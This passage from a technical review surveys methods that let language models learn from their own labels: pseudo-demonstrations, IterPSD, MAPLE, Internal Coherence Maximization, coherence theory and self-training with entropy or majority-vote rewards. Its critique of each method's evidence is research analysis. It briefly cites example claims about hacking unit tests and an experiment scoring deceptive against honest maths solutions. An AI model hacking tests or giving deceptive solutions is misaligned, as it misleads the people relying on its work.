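| Translation, GPT-4o | 39.7 | – | 38.6 | 39.1 |
| Reasoning, GPT-4o-mini | 56.6 | 52.0 | 55.2 | – |
| Reasoning, GPT-4o | 63.2 | 63.9 | 63.9 | – |

The translation scores measure overlap with a reference translation, and the other scores are accuracies. Verbalised confidence gave the best translations in all six languages with both models. Self-consistency was slightly better for classification, and no measure was clearly best for reasoning. The differences are mostly small, so verbalised confidence seems a good choice because it needs only one call.

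Many of the differences in this study are too small to interpret one by one. The test sets contain between 99 and 200 items. At an accuracy of 75% on 200 items, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 200} \approx 0.031$$

or about 3 points. The published margins are mostly below one point, but they only cover variation between three runs on the same items, and many of the other results come from a single run.

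Gu and colleagues also report the best prompt size for each task without describing a separate data set for choosing it. If six sizes were equally good and had independent errors of 3 points, the best of them would look about 3.8 points better than it is. The actual bias should be smaller, because all sizes are tested on the same items and their errors are partly correlated. The 16-point gains on BANKING77 are much larger than this bias, but a 2-point gain on GPQA amounts to two questions.

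### More pseudo-demonstrations help up to a point

Accuracy usually rose with the number of pseudo-demonstrations and then fell. Gu and colleagues place the typical peak at 500 to 1,000 for classification and 100 to 200 for translation. Those ranges fit the GPT-4o results fairly well. But with GPT-4o-mini, the best number on three of the five classification tasks was 2,000, the largest they tried, so the results for those tasks show no peak.

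The study shows a trend in performance as the number of examples grows, with a turning point that depends on the task and the model. Its title refers to scaling laws, but the study contains no fitted formula. A scaling law would normally predict performance from the number of examples, for instance as a power of that number.

To find out why accuracy falls, the researchers filled equally long prompts with examples that had true labels. On the six data sets they tested, accuracy kept improving past the prompt size at which it had peaked with pseudo-demonstrations. Length alone therefore cannot explain the fall, which they attribute to accumulated errors in the pseudo-labels.

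The number of errors isn't a complete explanation either, because a larger prompt also contains more correct labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a prompt of 2,000 examples has four times as many errors as a prompt of 500 (200 rather than 50), but also four times as many correct labels. As with a classifier, though, the errors tend to follow a pattern. If the model regularly confuses two kinds of question about card payments, a larger prompt contains more examples of that confusion, which can make the model more likely to repeat it. This would be a form of confirmation bias, although the study does not examine which errors the prompts contained.

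### IterPSD: labels that help to produce more labels

In Naive-SemiICL, a pseudo-label never influences another pseudo-label. IterPSD, the second method of Gu and colleagues, works in rounds, much like the self-training loop for classifiers. With the settings that worked best on most tasks, each round goes as follows:

1. Choose 500 unlabelled inputs, a fifth for their similarity to inputs that already have labels and the rest for variety.
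2. Label them with a prompt that contains the true labels and all the pseudo-demonstrations accepted so far.
3. Add the confident new labels to the prompt.
4. If the prompt has more than 1,000 pseudo-demonstrations, keep only the 1,000 most confident.

The method stops when every input has a label. Working outwards from the labelled inputs resembles Yarowsky's approach.

With GPT-4o-mini and the better of two confidence measures for each method, the accuracies were:

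| Data set | Naive-SemiICL | IterPSD |
|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| CLINC | 73.5% | 78.5% |
| CLINC(D) | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| FewEvent | 69.0% | 73.5% |
| Financial PhraseBank | 98.0% | 98.5% |

CLINC sorts requests to a digital assistant into 150 intentions, and CLINC(D) sorts the same requests into ten subject areas. Two other tables in the paper give around 90% for CLINC and 60% to 70% for CLINC(D), so the paper must have swapped the two headings in at least one table. The gain from IterPSD is the same either way.

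The largest reported gain, 6.8%, is relative; in absolute terms it is 5 percentage points, or ten of the 200 test items. Each improvement is within two standard errors, but all five results improved, which makes a small real benefit plausible. The benefit on translation was inconsistent. Each round has to add at least 100 examples to avoid sampling noise, and accuracy falls after about 200, so only two or three rounds are practical.

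Gu and colleagues report that at least half of the inputs in each round should be chosen for variety. When they chose all of them for similarity, the pseudo-demonstrations became homogeneous and biased the predictions, which they compare to the confirmation bias that Arazo and colleagues found in classifiers. This is plausible, because if an early label is wrong, the next inputs resemble the mislabelled one, and the model labels them with the mistake in its prompt. But the evidence is thin, since the paper gives no accuracies for choosing by similarity alone and lists only experimental settings in which 50%, 80% or 100% of the inputs were chosen for variety.

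### Several rounds without any true labels

The 16 labelled examples stay in the prompt throughout IterPSD and give it a fixed point. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, leave them out. Their model first answers every question without demonstrations. In each later round it answers every question again, with a random selection of the other questions and their latest answers in the prompt. There is no confidence filter, but no label is final, so a wrong answer can disappear when the model reconsiders it alongside different examples. (They call this unsupervised in-context learning, although the prompts contain answers, unlike Agarwal and colleagues' unsupervised prompts.)

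On 13 language tasks, this raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 60.1% to 79.3%, close to the 82.6% it reached with true labels. The gap was wider on some tasks, such as separating subjective from objective sentences, where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 74.2%, compared with 89.2% with true labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 52.2% to 91.4% on GSM8K, slightly above its 89.9% with true labels. A jump this large suggests that the model could already solve most of the problems and mainly needed examples of how to set out an answer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 37.3% to 36.4%.

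Gadetsky and colleagues say their method requires a model that can learn from labels in a prompt, meaning it already does better with correctly labelled demonstrations than with none. They say repeated labelling works because it approximates a search for answers that support one another.

### MAPLE: choosing which inputs to label

The methods so far label a whole pool and then decide which labels to use. MAPLE instead decides which inputs are worth labelling. It starts with 20 labelled examples and a pool of up to 1,000 inputs, and links each input to the 20 that resemble it most. In the resulting graph, every unlabelled input $v$ gets a score for its likely influence on the labelled set:

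$$s(v) = \ln P - L \ln d$$

Here $L$ is the average length of the shortest path from $v$ to a labelled example, $P$ is the (geometric) average number of such shortest paths, and $d$ is the average number of links per input. If $d = 20$, an input two steps away with four shortest paths scores $1.39 - 2 \times 3.00 = -4.61$, while one three steps away with 40 scores $3.69 - 3 \times 3.00 = -5.31$. Distance matters most, since one extra step cancels out a twentyfold increase in the number of paths.

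The model labels the inputs with the highest scores. For each test question, MAPLE then uses the same kind of score to pick three-quarters of all the labelled and pseudo-labelled examples for the prompt. This last step makes little difference; on date questions, using the same prompt for every question changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

Chen and colleagues (2025) compared MAPLE with labelling random inputs and with labelling the inputs most similar to the test question. Averaged over prompts with 20 to 100 pseudo-labels, the accuracies were:

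| Task and model | Random inputs | Most similar inputs | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 76.3% | 77.0% | 78.5% |
| BANKING77, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.5% | 78.3% | 80.3% |
| Date, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.8% | 53.6% | 55.8% |
| Date, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.5% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| GPQA, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.7% | 34.3% | 37.1% |
| GPQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.3% | 42.9% | 44.3% |

MAPLE outperforms random inputs by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Individual results varied by about 1 to 4 points over five runs, so its consistent advantage across tasks is more convincing than any single comparison.

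MAPLE favours inputs close to the labelled ones, which resembles what IterPSD has to avoid. But MAPLE's score averages over all 20 labelled examples, so it probably ranks typical inputs above near copies of one example. MAPLE also labels everything in a single pass, so an early mistake cannot influence later labels.

More pseudo-labels did not always help. With randomly chosen inputs, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on GPQA fell from 36.2% with 20 pseudo-labels to 33.1% with 100, while its accuracy with MAPLE stayed at about 37%. On two reasoning tasks, accuracy with MAPLE also fell as the number of pseudo-labels increased. MAPLE has no confidence filter, and Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute these losses to wrong labels and irrelevant examples. When they varied the mix within a fixed total of 120 demonstrations, a larger share of true labels generally gave better results. Placing the true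 labels last, next to the test question, also helped, but less so when pseudo-labels greatly outnumbered them.

The labelled examples can also come from a different task. *From Cross-Task Examples to In-Task Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses correctly answered questions from a well-studied task, such as everyday knowledge, to help a model answer 100 questions from a new one, such as medicine. A small graph network then spreads these labels to 400 more questions without further calls to the language model. The network treats each question paired with a possible answer as a separate point, links similar pairs from different questions, and discourages labelling two answers to the same question as correct.

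They report that the resulting prompts outperform those built with earlier ways of borrowing examples and come close to prompts made from the new task itself. However, they used an earlier study's results to choose the best source task for each new task, and ranking sources this way requires true answers to the new task. They acknowledge that finding the right source without such results is an unsolved problem.

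### How a transformer can learn from unlabelled examples directly

In most of these methods, the model writes a label for each unlabelled input before the input goes into the prompt as a demonstration. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can also do something similar internally. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) study this in *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning*, using two round clusters of points centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The prompt pairs each point $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, which is 1 or −1, or 0 if missing.

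They prove that the best a single layer of simplified (linear) attention can do is to estimate the direction of $\mu$ by

$$\hat\mu = \sum_i y_i x_i$$

and to classify a new point by the side of the origin on which it lies along this direction. An unlabelled point has $y_i = 0$ and drops out of the sum, just as it added $\ln 1 = 0$ to the likelihood of a classifier. In their experiments, even 10,000 unlabelled points made no difference to a single layer.

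A second layer can use the first estimate to fill in the missing labels. It adds to each label a multiple of how far the point lies along the estimated direction:

$$y_i \;\rightarrow\; y_i + c\, x_i \cdot \hat\mu$$

The next estimate then includes the unlabelled points. Suppose the true direction is horizontal, and the prompt contains one labelled point at (1, 1) and two unlabelled ones at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). With $c = 0.5$, the values develop as follows:

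| | Label of (1, 1) | Label of (2, 0) | Label of (−2, 0) | $\hat\mu$ | Angle to true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) | 45° |
| After one update | 2 | 1 | −1 | (6, 2) | 18° |
| After two updates | 6 | 7 | −7 | (34, 6) | 10° |

Each update works like a round of self-training with soft pseudo-labels. Depth matters because each additional layer can carry out another round. Layers can also transform the points themselves, which speeds up the process so much that a few layers are enough. In the experiments, five layers came close to the best estimator of this kind.

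The unlabelled points reveal the line along which the clusters lie, but not which end is class 1. With unlimited unlabelled points and $m$ labelled ones, the error is

$$Q(1/\sigma) + Q(\sqrt{m}/\sigma) - 2\,Q(1/\sigma)\,Q(\sqrt{m}/\sigma)$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of each cluster and $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. The first term is the unavoidable error, and $Q(\sqrt{m}/\sigma)$ is the probability that the labels point to the wrong end. At $\sigma = 1$, the error is 26.7% with one label, 17.4% with four and 15.9% with ten, which is almost exactly the minimum. With no labels it is 50%, however many unlabelled points the prompt contains.

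Liu and Yang (2026), in *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers*, prove that a four-layer transformer can carry out one step of expectation–maximisation each time it writes an intermediate result, as in a chain of thought, so more steps don't require more layers. The transformer first estimates the centre of each class from the labelled points. It then uses only the unlabelled points, moving each centre towards the points that probably belong to it. With $N$ labelled and $M$ unlabelled points, the error above the unavoidable minimum shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N + \text{poly}(M)}$, where $\text{poly}(M)$ grows as a power of $M$. A method that uses only the labelled points cannot do better than $1/\sqrt{N}$. Liu and Yang present their approach as a way to avoid the biases of pseudo-labels, although the membership probabilities in each step are themselves soft pseudo-labels.

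Both proofs assume round Gaussian clusters, so the cluster assumption holds by construction. *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning* (Fan, Rosu and colleagues, 2025) allows more complicated shapes, such as a rolled-up sheet on which two points can be close in space but far apart along the surface. The early layers of its transformer connect each point to its near neighbours and compute new coordinates that follow the surface. The later layers use these coordinates to learn from the few labels. The unlabelled points improve the coordinates, and the method needs no pseudo-labels.

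The transformers in these three studies were trained on purpose-made prompts with some labels missing. Their results show what the architecture can do, but ordinary language models may not have learned to do it.

Li and colleagues also tried the idea on TabPFN-v2, an existing transformer that classifies rows of a table using labelled rows in its prompt. They had it assign soft labels to the unlabelled rows, added these labels to the prompt, and repeated the process. Average accuracy over 17 data sets rose from 68.8% to 72.4% after two rounds and 73.2% after five, though accuracy fell slightly on two of the data sets.

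Five rounds added an average of 1.4 points of accuracy on the six data sets with nearly equal classes, and 9.2 points on five others where one class is 5 to 18 times as common as the other. On all five, the final accuracy is still lower than always guessing the more common class would give, assuming the test rows have the same class proportions. On the most unequal one, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 92.8%, but always guessing the more common class would give 94.6%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model drifting towards a single answer, which raises accuracy on such data. The rule for choosing the best round would not detect this, because it only measures how certain the pseudo-labels are.

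## Can a model find labels that support one another?

When a model relabels its examples over several rounds, its answers may come to support one another, but the procedure doesn't measure this. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which scores a whole set of labels by how well they support one another and searches for the set with the highest score. ICM uses a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further on instructions or human feedback. The finished labels can go into a prompt or serve as training data.

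### Scoring a whole set of labels

ICM turns every task into claims to mark true or false, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". The main part of the score is mutual predictability:

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \ln P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

where $D$ is the set of claims $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$. For each term, ICM puts all the other labelled claims into the prompt and takes the probability that the model gives to $y_i$. The sum is high if the labels follow a pattern that the model can pick up from the examples.

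The other part counts contradictions:

$$\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_i \sum_j c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j), \qquad U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

Here $c$ is 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. (The paper describes $c$ as a consistency check, but the score subtracts it, so it must count contradictions.) Two labels contradict each other if they mark different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct, or if they rank A above B and B above A. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50.

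Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

With invented probabilities, four of the sixteen possible labellings might compare as follows:

| Labels of claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | $\mathcal{P}$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ at $\alpha = 50$ |
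|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true, true, true | 0.97 | −0.12 | 4 | −10.1 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |

"All true" is the most predictable labelling because three "true" labels in a prompt make a fourth very likely, whatever the claims are. It contains two contradictory pairs, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so the penalty is 4. At $\alpha = 50$ that equals only 0.08 nats of predictability, and "all true" still has the highest score. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising $U$ alone left many contradictions in the labels, so ICM takes a contradictory pair, tries only the consistent combinations, and keeps the one with the highest score. Claims 1 and 2 must then have opposite labels, as must claims 3 and 4, which rules out "all true".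 Of the four labellings that remain, the correct one scores highest.

A classifier that minimises entropy can collapse in the same way without a balance term. The rule for comparisons has a similar effect, because each comparison appears in both orders and only one can be true, so half of the labels are always "true". Without the rule, ICM almost always collapsed on Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses, but rarely on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The rule for mathematics gives less protection, since marking every solution false doesn't violate it.

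### The search

With 2,000 claims there are $2^{2000}$ possible labellings, so ICM cannot try them all. It uses a version of simulated annealing, a search technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution in order to escape from a dead end, and does so less often as the search goes on:

1. Give random labels to eight randomly chosen claims and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, with or without a label. Unlabelled claims that share a rule with a labelled one are about 100 times as likely to come up.
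3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable with all the other labelled claims in the prompt.
4. Repair any contradictions this causes.
5. Calculate the change in score, $\Delta$. Accept the new labels if $\Delta$ is positive, and otherwise accept them with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.
6. Lower the temperature $T$ and return to step 2.

At step $n$ the temperature is $10/(1 + 0.99 \ln n)$, with a minimum of 0.01. A new label with a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by $50 \times 0.105 = 5.3$, unless it also makes the other labels more predictable. ICM accepts such a drop 59% of the time at the first step and 1.6% at step 1,000. Wen and colleagues reduced $\alpha$ to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels.

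COSP and USP start from the model's zero-shot answers. In preliminary tests of ICM, labelling every claim at the start, either zero-shot or at random, often trapped the search in a poor solution. Starting with no labels gave nearly random results, because the model had too little context to infer the task. Starting with eight random labels worked well. In a test on TruthfulQA, even eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately, since the search can return to a claim and correct its label. However, a faster version of ICM for large data sets begins by having the model label every claim. It then relabels large groups of claims at once, which may help it recover from a poor start.

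### How well the labels work

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3.1 models, using 8 billion weights for the mathematics task and 70 billion for the others. The table compares models that learned from three sources of labels:

| Task | Supplied labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to GSM8K problems | 78.1% (true labels) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (true labels) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
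| Alpaca | 65.5% (crowd labels) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% (true labels) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

Without any examples, the base models got 48% right on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. ICM came within about a percentage point of true labels on all three tasks that had them. On Alpaca it did better than crowd labels, but each crowd label came from one person, while the test labels were the majority view of four people.

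In the gender task, the model had to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators labelled only 60% of 100 test pairs correctly, so their labels would have been a poor guide for a model that can reach 80% accuracy.

Wen and colleagues also made labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and these worked much less well in prompts. In classifiers, by contrast, random errors do less harm than systematic ones. This may be because examples in a prompt have to show the model which concept to apply. Random errors obscure the concept, whereas ICM's errors probably fit the model's own version of it.

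The largest test used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. Wen and colleagues used these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then trained an assistant to produce responses that scored highly. They evaluated the assistant with a stronger reward model from Anthropic's production system. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

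The reward model trained on ICM labels was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels, although with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM had done slightly better than human labels. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. High-quality human labels can therefore provide information that ICM does not draw out of the model.

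### Poems about the sun

To show the limits of ICM, Wen and colleagues invented a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They generated pairs in which only one poem mentioned it, and asked the model which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. It can find a concept that the model already associates with the task, but nothing in the task description or the unlabelled poems pointed to this user's preference.

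### A theory of coherence

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, ask why labels that fit together should be correct. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers as

$$\chi(y) = \sum_n \log_2 P(y_n \mid x_n,\; \text{answers } 1 \text{ to } n-1)$$

If the order of the questions makes no difference, this is the log-probability of the whole set. Language models satisfy that condition only approximately.

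Mutual predictability conditions each answer on all the others, while coherence conditions it only on the earlier ones, so the two scores can differ. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.99 to one set of answers, A, and 0.01 to another, B, and the sets differ on every question. Any one answer then reveals all the rest, so both sets have a mutual predictability of 0, the maximum. Coherence is −0.01 for A and −6.64 for B. In this extreme case, mutual predictability doesn't reflect B's low initial probability, whereas coherence counts it once.

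The most coherent answers can have more expected errors than less coherent ones. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a person has a 30% chance of using mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and a 17.5% chance of using mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the more coherent guess. But mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a total probability of 35%, so guessing them gives 0.7 correct answers on average, compared with 0.6 for mayonnaise on both.

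Qiu and colleagues show that debate between two copies of a model is an exact case of coherence optimisation. A simple form of bootstrapping, which feeds a model's answers back as examples, approximates coherence optimisation, and ICM optimises a close variant of the same objective.

Their main theorem assumes $N$ labelled examples. It considers the set of answers that maximises accuracy on those examples minus a penalty:

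$$\sqrt{\frac{2L(y) + b + \log_2 e}{2N}}$$

$L(y)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the whole set, which is $-\log_2 P(y)$ if $P(y)$ is its prior probability. The number $b$ sets how reliable the guarantee is. With probability $1 - 2^{-b}$, the accuracy is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{accuracy}] - \sqrt{\frac{2b}{N}} + \big(H[Q] - \mathrm{KL}[Q\,\|\,P]\big)\sqrt{\frac{2+o(1)}{bN}}$$

Let $Q$ be the distribution that generates the true answers. $H[Q]$ is its entropy, and $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far the prior $P$ is from $Q$. The guarantee is strongest when $P$ is as close to $Q$ as possible. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best prior available because it has learned from the largest sample. On this view, the pretraining data supplies the information that would otherwise come from labels.

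The theorem requires $b$ to be much larger than the number of bits needed to describe the answers. If the answers take 50 bits, $b$ might be 500, and the first square root in the bound is $\sqrt{1000/N}$. With 1,000 labels this term equals 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. With 100,000 labels it is still 0.1. Qiu and colleagues also note that the method with the best worst-case bound need not be the best in practice, and they have not compared it with other forms of regularisation.

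ICM uses no labelled examples, so the theorem does not cover it directly. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone is asymptotically equivalent to the labelled procedure if the model has already trained on the labels and the number of unlabelled examples is similar to the effective number of comparable labelled ones. Their argument assumes, without a general proof, that total training loss is roughly linear in accuracy times sample size and that averages over questions converge as the number of questions grows.

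In their experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion weights repeatedly resampled its answers to 100 GSM8K questions, using its other answers as examples. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the true answers. Earlier runs had occasionally collapsed, so the researchers drew half of the new answers using the original examples.

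### Simpler methods come close

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested which parts of ICM matter. They measured how much each method closed the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with prompts full of true labels. Random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the task. Two rounds of bootstrapping, with contradictions removed after each, closed 83% to 100%. Bootstrapping never calculates mutual predictability, although it may increase it indirectly. It also worked about equally well whether it started from zero-shot or random labels, so the trap that Wen and colleagues describe may be specific to their search.

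In a comment on *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the online post that announced ICM, the mentor of a follow-up project said they were "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who was also replicating the work, found that consistency seemed much more important.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the official code, even after confirming the settings with Wen and colleagues. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have required true labels. ICM is also slow, because each step recalculates the probability of every existing label. Labelling 256 examples took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

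They also found that true labels had leaked into the TruthfulQA test. The code treats the labels of two answers to a question as consistent if they match when the true labels match and differ when the true labels differ. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all marked wrong. The rule gives all four the same label, so a model that recognises one as wrong labels the other three correctly too. Part of the 90.9% may therefore come from the true labels.

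The simple methods also fell behind when the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to 30,000. Fine-tuning on true labels gained about 10 points, while most of the simple methods gained nothing and some dropped to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the model learns something new in larger training runs. They did not test ICM at this size.

### Labels that are coherent but wrong

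A set of labels can fit together perfectly and still describe the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built data sets to test for this. They tested bootstrapping, as a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute, and several methods that read a model's internal activations.

In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem, while a character in the prompt agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, probably because punctuation is less noticeable to the model than someone's opinion. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but bootstrapping and most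 other methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The task descriptions were clear, so a clear description is not always enough to make the labels match the intended concept.

Most methods also did poorly at detecting malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. Their confidence was about as high on political opinions as on mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no labels to check the results.

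Qiu and colleagues reply to the objection that coherence optimisation could settle on something like a conspiracy theory. They argue that most false systems contradict what the model learned in pretraining and are therefore less coherent than the truth. In one experiment, they asked GPT-5 for honest and deceptive solutions to groups of related mathematics problems. A model with 0.6 billion weights gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each solution separately, but the honest ones did better on a measure of how much the solutions in a group supported one another. The researchers concede that pretraining may not be enough to single out the right answers.

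The reply depends on pretraining favouring the truth over consistent errors. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models trained from scratch. Each mathematics problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave it 59.0%. When all the errors followed one false rule, the model gave it 48.8%, or 49.3% when both solutions were equally long. The exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution, for which the model gave the correct solution 55.6%. These models are tiny and the study did not involve ICM, but it suggests that a consistent falsehood can be as coherent as the truth if equally common in the training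 data.

For some tasks, coherence is closer to what the user wants. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to predict how people in a given country or political group answer survey questions. With Llama-3.1-70B, prompts containing ICM's labels scored 71.7% on international questions and 81.9% on American ones, about the same as prompts containing real survey answers (71.2% and 81.0%). Labels that were equally accurate but less coherent scored about eight points lower on both.

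Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to everyday moral judgements in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, and its labels were at least 81% accurate with each of four open models. It helped much less with questions about which outcome is more pleasant, raising Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 52% to 60%. They report that ICM reduced errors on statements about human rights from 12.0% to 4.1%. That result is harder to interpret because the test measures how consistently a model affirms these rights, so a model that had collapsed to answering "true" every time would presumably make no errors.

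ICM's success with surveys also depends on what the model has learned about a group. OLMo-3-7B did worse with ICM than with zero-shot prompting on three of four data sets, and the larger Llama showed no significant gain for Nigeria. Mahbub and colleagues then added four true answers for Nigeria, on the questions where ICM's labels were least certain, and ran the search again with those answers fixed. Accuracy reached 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the four questions at random.

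## Does it matter whether self-made labels go into the prompt or into the weights?

Pseudo-demonstrations stop influencing a language model once they leave its prompt. Training on the same answers changes the weights, as it does in a classifier, so it affects every later question. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) had a model answer each unlabelled question several times, with a few worked examples in the prompt, then fine-tuned it on every chain of thought that led to the most frequent answer. COSP also discards the chains that disagree with the majority, but it puts only five of the rest into the prompt.

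Majority answers can be nearly as useful for fine-tuning as true ones. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports slightly worse results with majority answers than with true ones on several Qwen2.5 models, but still an average gain of 6.14%.

In Huang and colleagues' method, the original model generates the training answers. In more recent methods, the model generates new answers as its weights change, so each update also affects later pseudo-labels.

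### Entropy minimisation without labels

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, train language models to be more certain, with no labelled examples in the loss. The model writes a solution $y$ to a problem $x$, and training lowers the total entropy of its next-token predictions along the way:

$$\sum_t H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

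where $y_{<t}$ is the solution up to token $t$.

They also tried reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, each solution gets a score called a reward, and the update makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is the negative entropy, so the model learns to write solutions in which it is most certain at each step.

They trained one model with 7 billion weights on 35,000 maths problems and another on 25,000 coding problems. The average accuracies were:

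| Training | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| Direct entropy minimisation | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, low entropy as reward | 42.9% | 27.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, majority vote as reward | 40.7% | – |
| Reinforcement learning, true answers | 43.9% | 27.5% |

The entropy reward raised maths scores by 18 points, compared with 19 for true answers. However, Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop reinforcement learning. If they measured accuracy on that set, as is usual, true labels still determined how long the model trained.

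Entropy minimisation improved accuracy much less where confidence was a poor predictor of correctness. Accuracy at predicting one person's values from their other statements rose from 65.9% to at most 66.3%. On the maths tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 19.6% to at most 20.5%, compared with 25.6% when it trained on true answers.

### A majority vote as the reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, reward agreement with the majority. For each question the model writes 64 solutions, and a solution with final answer $a_i$ gets the reward

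$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most frequent answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model then trains on 32 of the solutions and later votes again with its new weights. The training questions are the test questions without their answers, so the setting is transductive. Some of the accuracies before and after training were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
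|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The first three tests contain competition mathematics problems, whose answers can be almost any number. Gains were smallest on GPQA, whose questions have four options. This fits the COSP results, where agreement was also less useful on questions with fixed options.

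Shafayat and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of reward in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* and expect it to help as long as the majority answer is better than a single one. Once all the samples for a question agree, they all get the same reward, so none is above average and the model stops learning from that question.

Training can help even when many votes are wrong. On AIME, the majority answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right on only 37% of the questions at first, but 92% of the rewards matched those that the true answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose all ten solutions to a question are wrong, with two giving the answer 40 and the other eight each giving a different answer. True labels would give every solution a reward of 0. The vote wrongly rewards the two 40s but correctly gives the other eight 0, so 80% of the rewards are right.

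This is a weak explanation of why training works. The average reward in the example is 0.2, so the update makes 40 more likely and every other answer less likely. If one of the other eight had been correct, it would have become less likely too.

### SePT: training on every answer

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Can Help Itself*, use neither votes nor entropy. Their method, SePT, trains the model on every answer it writes, right or wrong, with the loss

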